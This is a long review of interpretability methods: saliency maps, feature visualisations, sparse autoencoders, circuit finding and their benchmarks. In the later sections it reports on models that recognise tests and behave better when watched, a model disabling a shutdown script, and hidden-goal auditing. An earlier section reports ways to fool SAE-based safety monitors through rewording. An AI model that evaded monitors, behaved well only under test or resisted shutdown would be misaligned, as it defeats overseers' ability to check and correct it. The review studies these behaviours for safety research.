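Feature visualisations have the same weakness, because these synthetic images look nothing like photos. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered image classifiers so that their units responded normally to photos but had unrelated visualisations. The visualisation of a feather unit could show donuts, and those of a whole layer could show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every visualisation in the last layer of Inception-V1, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy didn't change.

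They then tested whether visualisations are reliable in unmanipulated networks. They compared the activations that a visualisation of a class produces with those that photos of the class produce, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photos of the same class and 0 means as similar as photos of different classes. The scores stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of Inception-V1's layers and rose only in the last third. The test covered only visualisations of units in the last layer, but those are the units whose meaning is known.

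Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on all methods of this kind. A visualisation shows roughly which images activate a unit most. But even if we know exactly which images give the unit's lowest activation, 0, and its highest, 1, a new photo could still give 0.1 or 0.9. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a better prediction than always answering 0.5. The theorem covers the worst case, and people in the study by Borowski and colleagues did better than guessing, though mostly on easy photos.

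The paper recommends using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. It also cites evidence that the usual safeguard, looking at real photos that activate the unit, can be manipulated too.

### One word changes the features

People label SAE features mostly from real text, so these tricks with synthetic images don't apply directly. Ghorbani's altered photo is a closer parallel. The equivalent for SAEs would be a small change to a prompt that activates different features.

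Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced or added a single token in short texts, choosing it to change the most active features as much as possible. Only about 20 to 30 percent of those features stayed the same. When they instead chose the token to make the features match those of an unrelated text, the number of features the two texts shared nearly doubled. They could also switch off about 90 percent of the individual features they targeted.

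To see whether the language model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations to detect properties such as whether a request was harmful. On the altered texts, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. So the model's activations still encoded the main property, even though most of the SAE features listed were new.

However, the probes tested only one broad property per dataset. A request can remain harmful while its subject changes, and the features may have tracked that change correctly. Li and colleagues assume that editing one token changes the meaning only slightly, which is doubtful in a text of 10 or 20 tokens.

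Their test with ordinary synonyms avoids some of this problem. A language model replaced one word with a synonym that was not chosen to disrupt the explanation, and 66 to 73 percent of the strongest features stayed the same. None of the individually tracked features switched on or off. Everyday rewording therefore changes part of the list but does not seem to change its strongest entries.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran similar tests on SAEs and transcoders for five families of language models. They listed the 20 strongest features before and after a change, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For example, if 15 of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The table shows average overlaps across layers.

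| Model and method | One synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The results vary so much that neither method is clearly more stable. These figures are for the most damaging rewordings found, and even more damaging ones may exist. But the synonyms came from a dictionary database, and a listed synonym doesn't always fit the sentence.

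Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the active features in a TopK SAE can change after a paraphrase partly because the SAE keeps a fixed number of them. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and the top three scores are 5.00, 1.02 and 1.01. After a paraphrase, the scores are 4.95, 1.00 and 1.01. The activation has hardly changed, but the third feature has replaced the second.

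In GPT-2, about 94 percent of the active features closest to the cut-off dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it. Rare features, which are active on 0.5 to 5 percent of tokens, were affected most. A rare feature had a 64.5 percent chance of surviving a paraphrase when the SAE kept 32 features active, but only a 49.7 percent chance when it kept 128, even though reconstruction improved. An extra training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors raised survival by 8.8 percentage points.

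This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues saw similar fragility in Gemma's SAEs, which use a learned threshold for each feature instead of a ranking. But a feature just above its threshold may disappear just as easily.

### Is the explanation or the model fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the heatmaps they manipulated were still accurate. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, so after a small change to the input, the new map correctly measures the sensitivity at the changed input. If the two maps differ greatly, the network is fragile. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) supports this view, because networks that better resist adversarial changes to their inputs also have saliency maps that are easier to interpret.

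This defends the gradient as a measurement but not the way people used it. A doctor who looks at a heatmap wants to know which part of the scan led to the diagnosis, and the diagnosis stayed the same when the heatmap changed. The defence also doesn't cover retrained models. Heo and colleagues also manipulated the heatmaps of a network trained to resist adversarial inputs, and their test with altered pixels showed that the new maps pointed to the wrong places.

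Some of the fragility of SAE explanations comes from the model itself. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next token after 21 percent of single-synonym replacements. They also retrained an SAE to match GPT-2's activations across whole regions of reworded inputs, not only on the original text. This cut their upper bound on the error by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived every rewording, which they attribute mainly to GPT-2.

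That conclusion is premature. Their proof gives only the minimum number of features that survive, so many more may survive in practice. Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features, so a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that a change in features reflects a change in the model. The near-ties that Huang and colleagues found are more clearly a fault in the method.

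A good explanation changes when the model's computation changes and stays the same otherwise. An explanation can therefore be too stable. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE whose features are always on, which would pass every rewording test but explain nothing. Guided backpropagation was also too stable. A drop in overlap between explanations means little without a measure of how much the model's computation changed.

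### Who has a reason to mislead?

Li and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where the person giving an explanation and the person using it want the same thing, from adversarial ones. A developer debugging their own model, for example, is in a cooperative setting and needs explanations that survive ordinary rewording. They can rerun the analysis on several paraphrases and keep the features that persist. Adversarial tokens matter much less to them, because nobody is choosing tokens to distort the explanation.

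A user may have a reason to choose a wording that changes the explanation. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a safety auditor reads SAE features to decide whether to block a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. Evading monitors is a research area of its own, and the risk applies to any safety system that relies on reading a model's internals.

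Developers can also have a motive to manipulate explanations. Heo and colleagues describe a company whose income-prediction model is biased by race. The company could find it easier to retrain the model to hide the bias than to remove it, and a regulator who sees only the retrained model has no original to compare it with. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations are not a reliable tool for auditors who didn't train the model themselves.

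The SAE studies above changed only the input, so they don't show whether a developer could retrain a language model to mislead the people labelling its features. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models that misled interventions without changing any answers on the benchmark prompts, which suggests that such retraining may be possible. An auditor with access to the weights could train a separate SAE and compare its features with the developer's. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that, even without tampering, SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated.

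## Do competing methods agree, and can benchmarks sort them?

Two researchers can explain the same model differently just because they chose different methods, and users of saliency maps often ran into this problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then ran six methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, on the same predictions. On a classifier of news stories, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photos, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, 86 percent of their answers showed that they either used a rule of thumb, such as picking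 a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. On a dataset about criminal defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The two pairs measure different things, and each can be right for a different baseline. But a data scientist who wanted to know why a model had rejected a loan application had no accepted test for choosing between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This reduces the disagreement but doesn't show that any of the explanations is right.

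### Ten new autoencoders in a year

New sparse autoencoder designs appeared even faster. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten variations on the original 2023 design, all from 2024. The table shows the original and five of the best-known variations.

| Design | What changed | Main selling point |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The original design, with a penalty on unit strengths | Features that are easier to read than neurons |
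| Gated | Separate steps decide whether a unit is on and how strong it is | Better reconstruction with the same number of active units |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest units on each token, with no penalty on their strengths | The same |
| JumpReLU | Each unit has its own learned threshold | The same |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the average number of active units, so some tokens can use more | The same |
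| Matryoshka | The first units must also reconstruct the activation by themselves | Less absorption, at a small cost in reconstruction |

Some of these changes repaired real faults. Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, credit discussions of shrinkage with inspiring the gated design. Shrinkage means that training understates a unit's strength. Suppose one unit reconstructs an activation of length 5, and the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the unit's strength, with $\lambda = 1$. At strength 5 there is no error and the loss is 5. At strength 4.5 the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 4.75, so training favors the lower strength.

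Most of the SAE designs competed on reconstruction at a given sparsity, which is close to what SAE training already optimises. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could, in theory, give each activation its own unit, reconstructing every activation perfectly with one active unit while explaining nothing. SAE researchers at least had a number to compare, whereas saliency researchers had preferred maps that looked right, but a better reconstruction score didn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

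### Two circuits for one task

Circuit-finding methods also disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG and relevance patching, two fast ways of estimating patching effects, on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of the model's attention heads and feedforward blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

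They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which Ladner and Althoff also used to compare lists of features. The index is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0.

The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, these values correspond to sharing about 37 percent and 72 percent of their components. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

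The researchers also ablated one task's circuit and measured accuracy on another task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, on average. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and makeup, so the circuits weren't arbitrary. But they consisted largely of parts that the model needs for many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feedforward blocks.

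Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. But a typical prompt's circuit shared only about 4 percent of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

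Overlapping circuits may be correct, since models may really reuse the same parts for many tasks, as the paper suggests. For one task, addition, removing the components found only in its own circuit cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. But reuse can't explain why two methods find such different circuits for one task.

### One method, many circuits

A single method can also give different circuits when researchers rerun it on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt in the indirect object task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation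 often exceeded the average.

They then built 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The index was about 0.8 when they generated fresh prompts or paraphrased the old ones. This is puzzling, because fresh prompts should change the result at least as much as resampled ones.

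Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On a task where Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has to complete a year later than the one in the prompt, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared three connections. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, so this error rate doesn't help a researcher choose between them.

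The same paper's results on the indirect object task are weaker evidence of instability. The circuits there had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so they were poor approximations of it. Méloux and colleagues also note that the Jaccard index counts every connection equally. The index could therefore be low even if only a circuit's less important connections change.

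### SAEBench

If methods disagree, one solution is to score them all on the same tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including reconstruction, auto-interpretability, absorption, sparse probing, the editing test about Paris and Japan, and two measures they created.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained to recognise a profession from biased data, in which one profession is always male and the other always female. The probe learns to use both profession and gender. The researchers ablate the few SAE units most associated with gender and check how much better the probe becomes at recognising profession alone. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes. The researchers ablate the units that matter most to one probe and check whether the other probes are unaffected.

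The ranking of the designs depended on the measure. With fewer than 100 active units, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka came fifth of seven. But at the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight measures. The original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction, but its less sparse versions did best at probing with a single unit. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs with similar effects on the model's predictions can get very different SAEBench scores.

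Karvonen and colleagues decided against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. This is reasonable, but someone promoting a new design can then usually find a measure on which it does well.

### Testing the tests

Chanin, who had helped develop SAEBench, audited six of its measures in 2026. He left out absorption, the measure he had worked on, because it is meant to diagnose one fault, not to judge overall quality.

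He first ran the measures five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Average score | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference between two SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 units | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 units ablated | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
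| TPP, 50 units ablated | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

With a single run each, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 on this version of TPP for the difference to be meaningful, and the average score is only 0.094.

Chanin next scored four SAEs repeatedly during training. A useful measure should generally rise as an SAE improves, but with 500 units ablated, both SCR and TPP fell, so training seemed to make the SAEs worse. With only 10 units ablated, a standard setting, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

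Chanin then used artificial data with 16,384 known features, where he could check each of 35 SAEs against the correct answer. He also built a perfect SAE from the true features. On SCR with 10 units, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 units, SCR scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score lower. For TPP with 10 units, the correlation was about zero. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

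Chanin's audit weakens some earlier results. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that SCR and absorption separated the designs most clearly, with Matryoshka-style designs ahead by 30 to 40 percent. The audit undermines the SCR result but not the absorption result. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) evaluated a new training method on five SAEBench measures, including SCR and TPP.

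The other measures did better but still often failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that exceeded random variation, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. On artificial data, sparse probing scores did track how well SAEs matched the true features. But when the probe used 16 units to detect a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test was too easy to tell the better SAEs from the worse ones.

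The audit has limits too. Chanin followed training in only one language model, and he couldn't run auto-interpretability or the Paris test on artificial data because they need real text or a real model. When he changed the artificial data, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is a good reason to distrust SCR, but it also shows that how reliable a measure looks can depend on the data used to check it.

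### A benchmark for circuits

SAEBench compares only SAEs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares different kinds of method on fixed pairs of prompts and keeps a private test set. One part of it tests methods for finding circuits. To avoid depending on one circuit size, it measures faithfulness $f$ at several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and computes two scores:

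$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that uses a share $k$ of the connections. CPR measures how well the circuits perform the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's have 1.0. The first method has the better CPR, 1.5 against 1.0. The second has the better CMD, 0 against 0.5, because its circuits put the right answer ahead by exactly the same margin as the full model does.

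A version of EAP-IG did best overall. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). EAP-IG approximates patching every connection separately, but the full patching method sometimes did worse. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, full patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because patching is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts. Testing connections one at a time may also be a poor guide to what happens when many change together.

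The other part of the benchmark tests how well a method locates a concept, such as a city's country, inside the model. Distributed alignment search did best, which is unsurprising because it is trained to find that concept. SAE features did no better than the model's activation dimensions, a result that Mueller and colleagues compare with SAEs' poor results on the steering benchmark AxBench.

### Can a score end a bad idea?

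Some researchers argue that the quick work and weak statistics common in machine learning aren't good enough for interpretability. People can still make progress on image classifiers this way because accuracy on a public test soon shows whether a new idea works. No comparable score shows whether someone has understood a network, so weak methods can spread until somebody thinks of a test that exposes them, as happened with saliency maps.

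Mueller and colleagues are more optimistic. They say their benchmark clearly separates methods, which makes them more confident that the field has made real progress. They have a point, because the benchmark gives random circuits bad scores, and a result like the one for SAE features could lead people to drop a method.

A public competition on the benchmark supports both sides. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose effects kept changing sign, which addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, and it did especially well on CMD. Another team averaged the scores of several existing methods and did best on CPR. The organisers conclude that there was no clear winner.

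In the benchmark's part on locating concepts, one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. Average accuracy at finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58 to 70 percent, which improves the method's leaderboard score whether or not the concept is in the model. But Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible non-linear maps can match an algorithm even to a random network. Arad and colleagues cite that result and say the field needs more controls to show that the concepts are in the model.

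Current benchmarks are better at detecting large differences between methods than at ranking similar ones. In Chanin's audit, the measures agreed moderately when ranking very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all when ranking similar ones (0.08). This is a serious weakness because new designs often differ only slightly from their predecessors.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers don't know which circuit an ordinarily trained model has learned. They can force a model to learn a particular circuit, but it may not resemble ordinary models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes one such model, built to perform the indirect object task with a known circuit. Patching every connection separately found that circuit less well than random scores did, with an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44. On the same task in GPT-2 small, the same method had the best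 CMD of all the methods tested. The poor result could be due to a fault in the method, the small number of prompts or the unusual model, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

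## Do the newer methods beat simple alternatives on practical tasks?

Researchers don't know the true circuit in an ordinary language model, but they can test whether a method helps with a task that has measurable results, such as catching harmful requests. If a simpler method does the task just as well, there is little practical reason to use the more complicated one.

Saliency maps did badly on this kind of test. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and others deliberately introduced faults into image classifiers, for example by training them on wrong labels, and showed people the classifiers' predictions along with saliency maps. People judged the classifiers mainly by their predictions and failed to identify the faulty ones from the maps. In a 2022 follow-up, the maps also did little to help people detect that a classifier relied on a spurious cue, such as a blurred background, when they didn't know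 which cue to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained classifiers (probes) to detect harmful requests and checked whether they still worked on new kinds of request. A plain probe uses every number in the activation, so it can easily learn incidental patterns in the training data. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and therefore to work better on new kinds of request.

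They used 4,046 training prompts and the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmful-looking text came with a harmless instruction, such as counting its words. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

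The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. Probes on about 20 SAE features separated the training examples well but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE also lost some of the information. A probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 below a probe trained on the real activations when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, but 0.048 below on the new prompts.

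The plain probe's success is surprising, since one of the probes in *False Sense of Security* fell to 0.5 percent accuracy on new harmful requests. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues had cleaned their data after an SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They acknowledge that this cleaning helped the plain probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

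Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

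The study tested whether a researcher who already has the five standard classifiers gains anything by adding SAE probes. The researcher picks the method that scores best on validation data, and that method is then scored on separate test data. Suppose the best standard classifier scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher would choose the SAE probe and end up with a worse classifier than they would have had without it.

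Under normal conditions, this procedure chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak comparison method may explain it. The Anthropic probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last token. For a fair comparison, the Anthropic researchers had also taken the highest value of each raw activation dimension, but this works poorly because single dimensions rarely mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which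 tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned direction $q$ sets how much each token counts, and the learned direction $v$ detects the property. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard classifiers on 2.2 percent of datasets. When SAE probes could use the whole prompt, they won on 19.6 percent, but this fell to 8.7 percent against a set of methods that included the new probe.

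### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputes what these experiments show about SAEs. He expects that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that work better on new data. He thinks the experiments test a more general idea, that a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few concepts. In his view, a fairer test would have people read the feature labels and decide which features the probe may use.

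Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this, using a language model instead of people to rank eight features by their relevance to a task. The researchers then dropped the least relevant. On two of the three tasks, this raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 and 0.052, recovering little of what the probes had lost. The features themselves were often the problem. A person reading the labels would have kept one that seemed to detect the phrase "living room", but its AUROC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 after translation into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase.

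DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that they would have been content if SAEs had come close. They took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Another commenter objected that a labelled dataset reflects people's idea of harm, while the model's own idea may be slightly different, so an SAE could describe the model's idea correctly and still score worse. The commenter suggested that a better test of an explanation is whether features predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request.

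### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tests methods for making a model write about a chosen concept, a task that SAE researchers had often used as a showcase. It takes 500 concepts at each of four layers of Gemma 2 models from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it. The other methods learn each concept from up to 144 examples written with the help of a language model.

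A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept in nonsense sentences. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept.

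| Method | How it represents the concept | Steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written instructions | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | A cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | The feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
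| SAE feature, reselected | The feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | The direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | No activations, only the words in the text | Not tested | 0.914 |

SAE features performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and also worse than the difference in means, which takes almost no computation. A classifier that only counts words detected the concepts better than the labelled features did, though this partly reflects regularities in the text, which was written by a language model. Integrated gradients, the saliency method, scored 0.426 on detection, worse than guessing.

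The SAE features' scores depend partly on their labels. For example, steering with a baseball feature labelled "American sports" may produce text about baseball and still get a low concept score. Wu and colleagues say the poor results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling. But choosing features with labelled examples raised detection to 0.917 without improving steering, so better labels don't seem to be enough to improve steering.

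Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that choosing better features does help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches on each site. They also dropped features with a low "output score", an estimate of how well a feature steers.

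Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on several sites but still below prompting. Steering with 100 random features and the published labels did about as poorly as in *AxBench*.

Choosing a separate steering strength for each feature probably doesn't explain Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement. They present it as a change from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for every concept too. The comparison with LoRA is also weak, because the LoRA score comes from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting did clearly better on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have done better on them as well.

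Their result for the concept rating is more convincing. With the new labels, steering with a feature put the concept into the text nearly as well as prompting did, but with the published labels it did much worse. This held even when they didn't use the output score to choose features. So for these features, a label based on when the feature is active also predicted what the feature makes the model write. But the test covered only the best matches among the about 131,000 features in each SAE.

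Even so, the remaining gap to prompting matters for anyone who wants to control a model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Looking for something unknown

SAE training doesn't start from a chosen concept, so defenders of SAEs often recommend them for discovery. Smith and colleagues, for example, found a flaw through a question-mark feature, although other methods can find such flaws too.

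Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary classifier was also most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, so they could have found the flaw without an SAE.

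In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, an SAE feature for bad grammar repeatedly disagreed with the labels. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from 25 percent of the labels. An ordinary classifier had also pointed to the errors, but on the mislabelled sentences the single SAE feature matched the majority verdict much more often. This is one of the few clear wins for SAEs in the study. Ordinary methods won more often, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that promising early results for SAEs disappeared whenever the researchers found a strong comparison method.

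In a more demanding test of discovery, a 2025 auditing exercise, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of that year, counts finding the goal among the successes of SAEs. But Marks had acknowledged months earlier that semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning, also did well in the exercise. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought. However, semantic search requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

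Anthropic also used interpretability to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. To make the model less aware of being tested, Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between its activations for a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAE features did no better than this simple direction.

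The 8 percent figure is hard to interpret because steering can change more than the model's awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Several steering vectors stopped the model from saying it was being tested without making it behave worse. The experiment is good evidence that the 0 percent was misleading, but weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave in normal use.

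Some discoveries came from looking through features without a goal. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across SAE features that were active when the model knew something about a person or place. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unknown names, or say it didn't know the answer to simple questions. Steering is a better test of a feature than a readable label, because it tests a prediction about the model's behaviour.

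In other cases, researchers didn't need the model's internals. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a simulated computer, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

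### The pragmatic turn

In 2024 Stephen Casper, then a researcher at MIT, complained that interpretability papers relied on hand-picked demonstrations. He was criticising an Anthropic paper that found SAE features in one of the company's larger models and used them to steer it. He had published ten predictions about the paper before it appeared. In his judgement, it did the three things he had thought likely and none of the seven he had thought unlikely. For example, it found features relevant to safety but didn't show that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He praised the experiments but worried that Anthropic's approach served its public image more than safety.

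Casper wanted researchers to decide in advance what changes to make to a model, then compare SAEs with fine-tuning and other ways of making them. Defenders replied that it is worth knowing whether a method works on large models, and that only a company like Anthropic can run such experiments. Casper accepted that SAEs need a lot of computation before anyone can use them, which makes comparisons awkward, but he thought the comparisons were still needed. *AxBench* later ran something close to the test he had asked for, and its results supported his doubts.

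Google DeepMind's team came to agree with much of this. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs. In a later post, the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on how well they balanced reconstruction against sparsity. Six months of that work had taught the team little about whether SAEs would give a readable account of any activation.

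The researchers now call their approach pragmatic interpretability. They start each project from a long-term goal, such as catching a model that hides its aims, and choose a measurable task on today's models as a proxy for it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. They warn that the proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model admitting to itself that it should lie would do well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

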